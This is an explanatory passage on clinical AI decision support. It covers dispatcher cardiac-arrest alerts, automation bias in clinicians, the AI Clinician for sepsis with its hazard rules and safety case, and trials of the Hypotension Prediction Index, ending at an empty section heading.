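Most of the alerts were false, even though the software was fairly accurate. In the trial it detected 85.0% of arrests and wrongly flagged 2.6% of other calls (a specificity of 97.4%). As with the AI coach for heart surgery teams, false alarms outnumber true ones when the event is rare. The table shows the numbers per 10,000 calls, first with arrest in 1% of calls and then at Copenhagen's actual rate.

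| Per 10,000 calls | Arrest in 1% of calls | Arrest in 0.66% of calls |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests | 100 | 66 |
| True alerts | 85 | 56 |
| False alerts | 257 | 258 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 25% | 18% |

Blomberg and colleagues found that 17.8% of alerts in the trial were correct, which matches the last column. When the dispatchers themselves suspected an arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time, so they had good reason to trust their own judgement over the alert. At Copenhagen's rate of arrests, the software would need a specificity of about 99.4%, while still catching 85% of arrests, for half its alerts to be true. English call handlers reach that specificity but catch fewer arrests.

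It seems more likely that dispatchers learned that an alert was usually wrong than that the number of alerts was the problem. They saw 2,581 alerts in sixteen months, about five a day for the whole dispatch centre.

Acting on an alert can be worthwhile even when most alerts are false. If dispatchers had acted on every alert, including the hidden ones, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulance responses for each additional arrest recognised. A city with spare ambulances might well accept that, though recognising an arrest doesn't guarantee survival, and an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to other patients.

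### Why the alerts changed so little

Blomberg and colleagues concluded that dispatchers had not followed the alerts, and said that in hindsight they should have given the dispatchers more training. They also wanted a more specific model, so that more of the alerts would be relevant.

There was also little room for improvement. Blomberg and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers who saw no alert recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so the largest possible gain was 9.5 points. Dispatchers recognised only 77.5% of all 1,110 arrests among the calls that the software processed. The two groups of calls aren't quite comparable, because the trial excluded some calls, such as those where someone had already started CPR. Still, the difference suggests that the arrests the software could detect were mostly ones that people could detect too.

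The same dispatchers also handled calls with and without alerts. They may have learned from the alerts what an arrest sounds like and then done better without them, which would have made the two groups' results more alike. For these reasons, the trial doesn't prove that such alerts are useless, but it does show that the model's lead in the retrospective comparison poorly predicted the results when dispatchers used it.

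The researchers recorded which alerts dispatchers ignored, but that doesn't explain why. A dispatcher may have heard the patient talking in the background, which would be a good reason, or may have stopped reading the alerts. Warner and colleagues suggest a structured interview called the critical decision method for cases like this. Soon after the event, the interviewer reconstructs what the person noticed and which earlier cases came to mind.

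The nurses in the Ohio experiment trusted a misleading system too much, whereas the dispatchers seem to have been too skeptical of a useful one. This may be partly because the dispatchers had months to discover that most alerts were false, while a nursing student who sees only ten cases has very little chance to learn when a prediction is unreliable.

Later reviews describe little evidence on AI in emergency calls. In 2024, *Artificial intelligence to advance acute and intensive care medicine* described systems that listen to calls as commercial but still investigational. The July 2026 systematic review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* included only three studies on recognising cardiac arrest and starting the emergency response.

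CONCERN, an early-warning system for hospital wards, has had better results. It uses the timing and frequency of nurses' checks to produce an hourly risk score, on the theory that nurses watch a patient more closely when something worries them. *Nature Medicine* published a randomised trial of the system in April 2025. In Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, the trial's first author, Sarah Rossetti, credits CONCERN with faster interventions and better outcomes. It may help that CONCERN passes nurses' concern on to the rest of the team, whereas the Ohio system told nurses how concerned to be. But if nurses start to check patients less often because their scores are low, the software could treat the missing checks as further evidence that those patients are fine.

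### Automation bias in doctors

Doctors also follow wrong advice, even those with long experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These results show that experience gives only partial protection, but they don't predict error rates in practice, because few hospitals would keep a product that was wrong so often.

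*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. It tested 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

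That average includes the three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the errors did not lower scores on those cases, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably even larger among doctors who read the bad advice.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes an experiment that did make this comparison, with 223 healthcare professionals. Incorrect AI advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided, while correct advice greatly improved their accuracy. Morey and colleagues found the same pattern in nurses.

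Some doctors make the opposite mistake and get almost nothing from a capable system, as happened in Copenhagen. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

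The best evidence against widespread automation bias comes from real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial that examined whether the chatbot's output changed what doctors wrote in their notes. A classification program could barely distinguish notes from consultations with and without the chatbot, and the researchers concluded that doctors weren't simply adopting its text. This is evidence against copying, but it doesn't show how those doctors would respond to a plausible and dangerous error. The notes would also look alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

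### Training and interface design

The Pakistani trial shows that 20 hours of training doesn't eliminate automation bias. Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training reduces the bias.

The evidence for changing the interface is more direct. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, 72 doctors with AI training evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light colour for the advice on each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is about half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, though the two trials used different models and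 the true effect could be quite small.

The researchers set the traffic light by averaging ratings from three language models of different families. That should work well when they have planted an error in one model's advice, because the other models are unlikely to make the same one. It will probably work less well for natural errors, because models trained on similar text can all make the same mistake, and then the light would be green. The researchers could test this by repeating the trial with errors that ChatGPT made unprompted.

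Explanations can increase trust but can also lead clinicians to trust incorrect recommendations too much, according to a review of 45 studies described in Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026). The type of explanation also seems to matter. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several formats on radiologists. A trade press summary, *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, reports that step-by-step reasoning led to the best diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses made radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

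Step-by-step reasoning takes time to read, and most of these experiments gave doctors ample time. The Pakistani trial allowed 75 minutes for six cases, about twelve minutes each, whereas Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised an arrest in less than two. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomised studies of language models have used written cases or structured tasks. The study tested spoken consultations with live AI suggestions and also found signs of overreliance.

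People can read both the traffic light and the red bar quickly enough in an emergency, but the red bar misled the nurses. The bar showed the AI's estimate of the patient's danger, while the traffic light showed how far to trust the AI's advice. For a dispatcher with seconds to decide, a rating of the alert's reliability may be more useful than an explanation, as long as the rating isn't wrong in the same cases as the alert.

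## A safety case for AI advice on treating sepsis

The AI Clinician, a research system developed at Imperial College London, recommends doses for treating sepsis, whereas a warning leaves the clinician to work out what to do. Its developers later worked with safety engineers at the University of York to count how often its advice was dangerous and to make it safer.

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Blood pressure can fall so far that the organs get too little blood. Doctors give fluid into a vein to fill the circulation, and if that isn't enough they add a vasopressor, usually noradrenaline, which narrows the blood vessels. Patients who need both have septic shock, and *Artificial intelligence in health care* puts their hospital mortality at over 40%. Too little treatment leaves the organs short of blood. Excess fluid builds up in the body and can also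 damage the organs, and too much vasopressor can cause bleeding or a stroke. Doctors still disagree about the right balance, so an AI system has no agreed set of correct treatments to learn from.

### How the AI Clinician chooses a dose

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program looks for the sequence of actions that earns the most reward. Such programs usually learn by trial and error, which is unacceptable with patients, so this one learned from records of what doctors had done. The records came from 17,083 intensive care patients with sepsis in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*.

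The developers cut each patient's record into four-hour blocks. For each block, the software puts the patient in one of 750 states, which are groups of patients with similar measurements. An action is one of 25 combinations of a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose. The reward comes at the end and depends on whether the patient is alive after 90 days. In the 2018 paper, the total reward ranges from −100 to +100.

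The software uses the records to estimate *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*), the probability that a patient in state *s* who receives treatment *a* moves to state *s′*. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, the value of a state is

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s′*|*s*,*a*) *V*(*s′*)

so the best treatment is the one that leads, on average, to the most valuable next states. The software starts with some rule for choosing treatments, calculates the values under that rule, switches to any treatment that looks better, and repeats until no switch helps. If survival is worth +100 and death −100, a value of 60 corresponds to an 80% chance of survival (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100).

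This method can allow worse blood pressure now for a better chance of survival later. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) consider that an advantage in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, because doctors often give too much fluid to make the readings look good. On average, the AI recommended more vasopressor and less fluid than the doctors had given. The developers concede that four hours is a coarse interval. Blood pressure can collapse in minutes, so in an emergency the advice could be out of date before anyone reads it.

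### Why past records can produce dangerous advice

This kind of learning can go wrong when few patients have received a particular dose. Suppose 400 patients in some state received the usual dose and 80% survived, while four received an unusual dose and all survived. On these numbers, the unusual dose is worth +100 and the usual one +60, so the software recommends the unusual one. But if the true survival rate with the unusual dose were only 70%, all four patients would still survive about a quarter of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The software picks the highest of up to 25 estimates in each of 750 states, so it will tend to pick doses whose estimates are too high by chance.

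The developers tried to prevent this by letting the software choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often. But in 237 of the 750 states, nearly a third, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment 5% of the time or less.

Even a large sample can mislead if the records don't contain the reason for a decision. For example, people lose water through their skin and breath, and no device records it. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Sepsis* warns that an AI system might therefore recommend more fluid when the doctor can see that the patient already has too much.

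It is also hard to tell from the records whether the AI's advice is good, because the patients received the treatment their doctors chose. The developers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose doctors did what the AI would have recommended. If *G* is a patient's outcome and *w* is the patient's weight, the estimated value of the advice is Σ*wG* / Σ*w*. This estimate may depend on very few patients. The average record had about 14 four-hour blocks, and if doctors agreed with the AI half the time, only about one such record in 16,000 (2¹⁴) would match its advice throughout.

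Critics led by Jeter objected that, in their own analysis, this method usually rated a policy of giving no drugs above what the doctors did. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for that policy is based only on patients who received no drugs, and those patients are the healthiest. They said the AI's advice couldn't benefit from the same bias, because it favours more vasopressor than the doctors gave. This answers the objection well, but they also concede by it that the method can give a high score to a policy that would kill people.

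### Four hazards and a penalty

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, asked more narrowly how often the AI recommends something plainly dangerous. Three of the six authors had helped develop the AI Clinician, and two were safety engineers from York.

They began with the hazards of treatment, which are giving too much or too little of either drug. Expert clinicians refined the hazard scenarios over several rounds, and each hazard became a rule that a computer can check. The table shows the rules and how often doctors broke them in 984,269 recorded data points. Arterial pressure is the average over a heartbeat. Venous pressure, measured in the large veins near the heart, is a crude guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

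| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | How often doctors made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure left untreated | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Blood pressure driven too high | Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| Lack of fluid left untreated | Arterial pressure 55 or less, venous pressure 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
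| Fluid overload | Arterial pressure 75 or more, venous pressure 15 or more, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL of fluid an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

There is no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The original AI Clinician made significantly fewer unsafe choices than the doctors for three of the hazards. For untreated lack of fluid, which was rare in the records, the difference was not significant. The test treated every decision as independent even though many came from the same patient, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

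The researchers then changed the reward by subtracting 30 points each time a recorded decision broke one of the rules. They found this figure by trial and error. If survival and death were still worth +100 and −100, the penalty equals a 15-percentage-point drop in the chance of survival. The software should therefore avoid an unsafe dose unless the records suggest a larger benefit.

They retrained the system with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*,*a*) of how good each treatment is in each state. After each recorded decision, it adjusts the estimate:

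*Q*(*s*,*a*) ← *Q*(*s*,*a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*,*a′*) − *Q*(*s*,*a*)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, which is now −30 for an unsafe decision. The number α sets the size of the adjustment, and γ sets how much later rewards count. Because the penalty affects the estimates for earlier decisions, the software also learns to avoid treatments that tend to lead to unsafe decisions.

Doctors made one of the unsafe decisions at 21,489 data points, or 2.2% of the total. (The rows of the table add up to more than that, presumably because some decisions broke two rules.) The original AI recommended such decisions 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times. The retrained AI made 12% fewer unsafe choices than the doctors, but only about 6% fewer than the original AI.

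The improvement is modest, and most of the unsafe recommendations remain. A penalty only discourages a dose, and the states may be too coarse for the penalty to work well. If one state contains patients with arterial pressures of 50 and 60, both get the same recommendation. A separate program could check every recommendation against the four rules before it reached the screen, and would catch all the breaches. It should probably warn the doctor instead of blocking the dose, because some patients need unusual treatment. After certain brain haemorrhages, for instance, doctors deliberately keep blood pressure high.

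The comparison also makes the doctors look worse than they probably were. They tended to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who were otherwise less sick, which may have been a reasonable choice. Festor and colleagues tried to exclude patients for whom doctors had stopped active treatment, but admit some remained. They also counted the retrained AI's unsafe recommendations on the same data they had used to train it, so the result may not carry over to another hospital.

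Making the AI safer reportedly barely reduced its performance. The estimated value of its advice fell from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for the doctors. These figures are hard to believe as measures of survival. If the scale still ran from −100 to +100, 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survived and 0 would mean that half the doctors' patients died, whereas mortality in the original study was 22.5%. The claim that the safer AI performed almost as well therefore needs better evidence.

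### From hazard counts to a safety case

Judging whether the AI is safe enough to use takes more than a count of its unsafe recommendations. Someone also has to say how many would be acceptable, in which patients, and who would catch the rest. A safety case sets this out as a claim, its context, the evidence and the argument that connects them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and notes that engineers are supposed to maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired.

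The York group adapted the method to machine learning. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the machine-learning part must meet.
2. Turn them into requirements that engineers can measure.
3. Specify and collect the data, keeping some back for the final check.
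4. Train the model.
5. Check it on the data kept back.
6. Install it in the full system and test it there.

Each stage supplies part of the argument, and the team may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. The four rules for the AI Clinician come from the second stage. Under AMLAS, the team must set requirements for robustness as well as performance, so it must also show that the model copes with inputs that differ from its training data, such as readings from a faulty sensor.

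AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component. A companion method, SACE, covers the whole system, including the staff and the patient's path through the hospital, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*. The University of York's *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Intravenous Medication Management Systems (SAM)* project examined what assurance patients, staff and regulators need for highly automated drug infusion in intensive care, and whether current methods can provide it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Sculpting complex safety data* reports that the British Standards Institution referred to AMLAS in its draft of BS 30440, a standard for validating healthcare AI.

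For the hazard of untreated low blood pressure, part of a safety case for the AI Clinician could look like this:

| Part | Content | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Adults with sepsis in intensive care. The AI recommends doses and a doctor prescribes them. | |
| Main claim | Using the AI does not make untreated low blood pressure more likely. | Depends on the four claims below |
| The rule is right | An arterial pressure below 55 with almost no treatment is dangerous. | Expert opinion and published research, though experts disagree on the threshold |
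| The model follows the rule | The AI breaks the rule less often than doctors do. | The counts from the Boston records |
| The model is robust | It still follows the rule when a reading is missing or wrong. | None in the 2022 analysis |
| Doctors catch the rest | A doctor will notice and stop unsafe advice. | Simulation |

The argument is that the AI shouldn't leave more patients untreated if the rule describes the danger, the model seldom breaks the rule, and doctors stop most of the breaches. Listing these conditions makes the gaps easy to find. A hospital could not accept this case yet because there is no evidence of robustness.

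Festor and colleagues did not claim to have a complete safety case. They left out deployment testing and relied on the 2018 paper for the work on data. Hawkins and colleagues also wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples and engineers can compare its answers with the labels. Sepsis records have no label for the correct dose, so although engineers can show that the AI avoids clearly wrong doses, they have no such test for whether the remaining doses are good.

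### What doctors did with unsafe advice

The last claim in the table depends on human behaviour. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied this behaviour in a mock intensive care ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the bedside nurse. Each of 38 intensive care doctors treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor prescribed fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour and could ask for a senior colleague's opinion. The doctor then saw an AI recommendation and could revise the prescription. Finally, the researchers asked whether the doctor would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out automatically.

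The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. For each doctor, four were safe and two called for extreme doses. One unsafe recommendation was to increase the vasopressor dramatically for a patient with infected, leaky heart valves whose blood pressure was already high. The first recommendation was always safe, to give doctors some reason to trust the system.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead. The 92% rejection rate in the paper's abstract also includes doctors who didn't stop the advice but asked for a senior opinion.

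Counting those requests as rejections seems generous. No senior colleague gave an opinion, so the experiment can't show how often one would have stopped the advice. Doctors also asked for help in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation. They asked in 57% of cases after unsafe advice and 36% after safe advice, so unsafe advice did prompt some extra requests. Junior doctors asked more often than senior ones (70% against 28%). A hospital that relies on this safeguard needs a senior doctor who can answer quickly, which may be difficult to arrange at night.

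In one of each doctor's two unsafe cases, the nurse, whose role was to make things worse, made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind about whether to stop the advice. Two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, had decided to stop an unsafe recommendation and then let it through. With numbers this small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 18%. The experiment didn't test whether a nurse who spots a dangerous dose can persuade a doctor to reject it. That is probably more useful to know, because an experienced intensive care nurse would often be the first to object.

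Doctors in a real unit might catch unsafe advice less often than the study's participants did. The participants had no time pressure and spent several minutes on each patient. They also had good reason to be suspicious, because a third of the advice they saw was unsafe and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the AI prospectively. But doctors in a real unit can also watch the patient over time and consult more colleagues.

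The doctors in the simulation were reacting to extreme doses, so the 83% can't be applied to ordinary errors. In the Boston records, doctors gave almost no treatment in 54% of cases where arterial pressure was below 55, and many of them would presumably accept the same advice from a machine. If 1.9% of recommendations are unsafe and doctors miss 17% of those, about one decision in 300 would lead to unsafe treatment, but this estimate assumes that doctors are equally good at catching every kind of unsafe advice.

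### Whether explanations helped

The AI's screen in the simulation also showed four explanations. One described in words how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, and another gave the predicted change in short-term mortality. A third listed the five measurements that most influenced the recommendation, and a fourth showed the three most influential examples from the training data. If such explanations help doctors catch unsafe advice, doctors should look at them more when the advice seems wrong.

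Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) checked this in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, with the 19 doctors whose eye-tracking data were usable. They counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Unsafe recommendations drew an average of 962 fixations to the AI screen, compared with 704 for safe ones. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation got an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real effect.

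The doctors also didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more after unsafe advice. They may simply have compared the AI's dose with the one they had already prescribed, which takes only a glance. This could be why they resisted bad advice better than the nursing students in Ohio, who saw the AI's prediction alongside the data before deciding. If so, asking doctors to commit to a dose first would be a simple safeguard whenever there is time for it.

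Explanations may still be useful if they are good enough. In this experiment the explanations were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they weren't designed to expose the mistake. The experiment also had no comparison group without explanations. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment with non-clinicians in which adding an explanation made advice more influential, and the quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference.

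A manufacturer would therefore need direct evidence before arguing in a safety case that explanations help doctors catch errors. Favourable user ratings wouldn't be enough. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness on average, but their ratings of each type of explanation didn't correlate with how much they looked at it.

### Mistakes that a real model made

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) used the unaltered recommendations of a different sepsis model, including any mistakes. In records from 6,928 patients, these recommendations scored better than the doctors' decisions overall, but not in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems or those for whom the viable treatments varied widely. The estimates have all the problems of weighted importance sampling described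 above, but it makes sense that the model would do worst in complicated cases, which are also the ones where doctors most want help.

The researchers then gave six complex written cases to 228 American critical care doctors, who typically took less than two minutes for each decision. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. Without AI, the doctors chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. With a single recommendation from the model, they did so 56.3% of the time, but the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Following the recommendation every time would have given an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time.

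When the recommendation was poor, doctors often chose a similar treatment, such as the same vasopressor dose with slightly more or less fluid, and those choices were frequently optimal. Several said the advice made them think harder about the patient. But doctors moved towards the exact treatment the AI recommended about as much when it was bad as when it was good.

Instead of a single recommendation, some doctors saw a list of two or three options or a list of treatments to avoid. Those told what to avoid chose optimal treatments only 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those given a single recommendation. The researchers had expected both kinds of list to leave doctors freer to reason for themselves. When a system has to advise quickly, one clear recommendation may be safer than a list.

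### Confirmation bias and missing hazards

A common objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports existing beliefs. The manufacturer, which wants to sell the product, usually writes the case. The AI Clinician's hazard analysis shows how such bias could arise even with honest researchers. Developers of the system helped to choose the hazards, set the penalty and count the results, using the same records throughout. They disclosed many of the limitations, but a company under pressure to meet a launch date might not.

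Defenders can reply that a written argument is easier to attack than a general assurance that a product has passed its tests. AMLAS requires teams to state their assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties, so critics know where to look. It also requires separate data for the final check. A hospital or regulator could go further by having the team set the acceptable error rate before testing and paying an independent group to argue that the system is unsafe. These measures seem likely to work only if the independent group's findings can delay the product. Ready-made templates may make the bias worse, because it is easy to fill in a form without thinking about the danger. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites several such templates, including ones for autonomous systems and advanced AI models.

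The second objection is that a list of hazards protects patients only from those it includes. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their four hazards leave out many others, such as giving extra fluid to someone with heart failure or fluid in the lungs. Some failures have nothing to do with the choice of dose. If the hospital's software sends the AI another patient's blood pressure, the advice may satisfy every rule and still be dangerous.

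The usual answer to an incomplete list of hazards is to keep adding to it. Under AMLAS, engineers should keep analysing the model's outputs for new kinds of failure, and a safety case should change when staff report an incident. These updates are sensible, but they don't help the first patient exposed to a new hazard. A year without incidents doesn't prove much either, because it takes a very large number of trials to show that a failure is rare.

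General limits offer some protection against hazards nobody has thought of. The AI Clinician's developers set one by restricting it to treatments that doctors gave fairly often. They could also have it withhold advice when few past patients resemble the current one, and tell the doctor why. This would make the system less helpful in complex cases, but Sivaraman and colleagues' results suggest that its advice may not help much in those cases anyway.

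*Alignment Plausibility* (2026) proposes a more ambitious kind of safety case for healthcare AI, which would argue that a system can be trusted to behave as its role requires even without constraints. The paper concedes that the science needed to test such a claim is still immature. For drug doses in sepsis, a claim that relies on limits, automatic checks and a doctor's final decision is much easier to support. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) similarly considers decision support appropriate for now, but says that unsupervised use needs stronger evidence because most existing studies only look back at old records.

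## Predicting and controlling blood pressure during anaesthesia

The AI Clinician's four-hour blocks would be far too long for an operating theatre. Anaesthetic drugs lower blood pressure by relaxing the vessels and weakening the heartbeat, and bleeding can lower it further within a minute or two. Most anaesthetists try to keep the mean arterial pressure (MAP) at 65 mmHg or above, because below that the kidneys, heart and brain may get too little blood. Patients who have low pressure during surgery suffer more kidney injury, heart damage and strokes afterwards, and more of them die. This doesn't prove that low pressure causes the harm, since sicker patients are also more likely to have low pressure.

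Low pressure is very common. In *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2025), Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues analysed 91 long operations in Amsterdam. In 80 of them, the pressure stayed below 65 for at least a minute, and patients spent 12% of the monitored time in such episodes. The anaesthetist has to notice the fall, work out the cause, give a drug or fluid and wait for it to act, so a few minutes' warning could be valuable.

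### How the Hypotension Prediction Index works

The Hypotension Prediction Index (HPI), from the American company Edwards Lifesciences, was the first commercial AI model for predicting low blood pressure. It usually takes its input from an arterial line, a thin tube in the wrist artery that records the pressure wave of every heartbeat. The software updates its values every 20 seconds, according to *Acumen IQ sensor for predicting hypotension risk*, a briefing from NICE, the British body that assesses medical technology.

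The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of machine learning. The developers started with more than 2.6 million candidate features of the pressure wave and kept 23. If *x*₁ to *x*₂₃ are the features and *b*₀ to *b*₂₃ are weights that the software learned from past patients, the index has roughly this form:

HPI = 100 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₂₃*x*₂₃))

The index is 50 when the weighted sum is 0 and 85 when the sum is about 1.7. At 85 the monitor sounds an alert. If the index stays there for 40 seconds, a window pops up and suggests treatment. Edwards keeps the features and weights secret.

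A high index doesn't show why the pressure is about to fall, so the monitor also displays measurements that help the anaesthetist find the cause. If the amount of blood per heartbeat varies a lot as the patient breathes, the patient probably needs fluid. If the pressure rises slowly at the start of each beat, the heart may be pumping weakly. If neither is true, the vessels are probably too relaxed and the patient needs a vasopressor. Most trials gave anaesthetists a protocol of this kind along with the index, so any benefit might come from the protocol or the extra measurements rather than the index.

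The classification in FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index Feature Software* covers using the index alongside other vital signs and patient information, but excludes using it alone to direct treatment.

### Time-weighted average hypotension

Most of the early trials measured success by time-weighted average hypotension (TWA), which combines how far the pressure fell below 65 with how long it stayed there. For an operation that lasts *T* minutes,

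TWA = (1/*T*) ∫ max(0, 65 − MAP(*t*)) d*t*

Suppose that during a 200-minute operation the pressure is 60 mmHg for ten minutes, 55 mmHg for four minutes, and above 65 mmHg the rest of the time. The area below the 65 mmHg threshold is 5 × 10 + 10 × 4 = 90 mmHg-minutes, and dividing by 200 minutes gives a time-weighted average (TWA) of 0.45 mmHg.

A patient who spends 90 minutes at 64 mmHg gets the same time-weighted average (TWA) score as one who spends three minutes at 35 mmHg. The first is probably fine, while the second is close to cardiac arrest. A trial that reports only TWA can therefore miss this difference.

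### Trials of the index

Early trials of the Hypotension Prediction Index had mixed results. Wijnberge, Geerts and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of a Machine Learning–Derived Early Warning System for Intraoperative Hypotension*, found less hypotension with the index than with standard care. In a 2021 trial with 99 patients, *The Use of the Hypotension Prediction Index Integrated in an Algorithm*, the median time-weighted average (TWA) of hypotension was 0.16 mmHg with the index and 0.50 mmHg without it. But the index group also spent more time with high blood pressure and received more of the vasopressor phenylephrine.

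Maheshwari and colleagues found no reduction in hypotension in a pilot trial with 214 patients. According to *The Incidence of Perioperative Hypotension in Patients Undergoing Major Abdominal Surgery*, they thought anaesthetists had not followed the alerts, perhaps because the warnings came too late or the protocol was too complicated. Dispatchers in Copenhagen also seem to have disregarded their alerts.

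Two small trials from 2025 add to the evidence that the package can reduce low pressure. *Artificial intelligence-based predictive hemodynamic monitoring in conjunction with goal-directed therapy* reports a pilot with 75 patients having major face, ear, nose or throat surgery. The median time below 65 was 7 minutes with the index and 46 minutes with standard care. A third group got a treatment protocol without the index, which is the right way to isolate the AI's contribution, but with 25 patients per group the trial could detect only a large difference. *Year in Review 2025* describes a trial by Habicher and colleagues with 150 patients having lung surgery. The index group had less low pressure but no less kidney injury (5 of 75 patients, against 3 of 71).

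The largest of these trials, *Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025), measured patients' outcomes after surgery. It randomised patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan, all already experienced with the index, and analysed 917 of them. In the index group, anaesthetists followed a protocol whenever the index passed 80. Moderate or severe kidney injury occurred in 6.1% of the index group and 7.0% of the standard group, and complications of any kind in 31.9% and 29.7%. Neither difference was significant. The index did change treatment, since 89% of patients in that group received drugs to support their blood pressure, compared with 77% in the standard group.

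The researchers in this trial did not record blood pressure during the operations, so nobody can tell whether the index failed to prevent low pressure or prevented it without helping the patients. They also designed it to detect a fall in kidney injury from 10% to 5%, which was optimistic. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 46% reduction in risk to a 49% increase. Detecting a more plausible reduction of a fifth, from 7.0% to 5.6%, would take about 9,400 patients.

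### Does preventing low pressure help?

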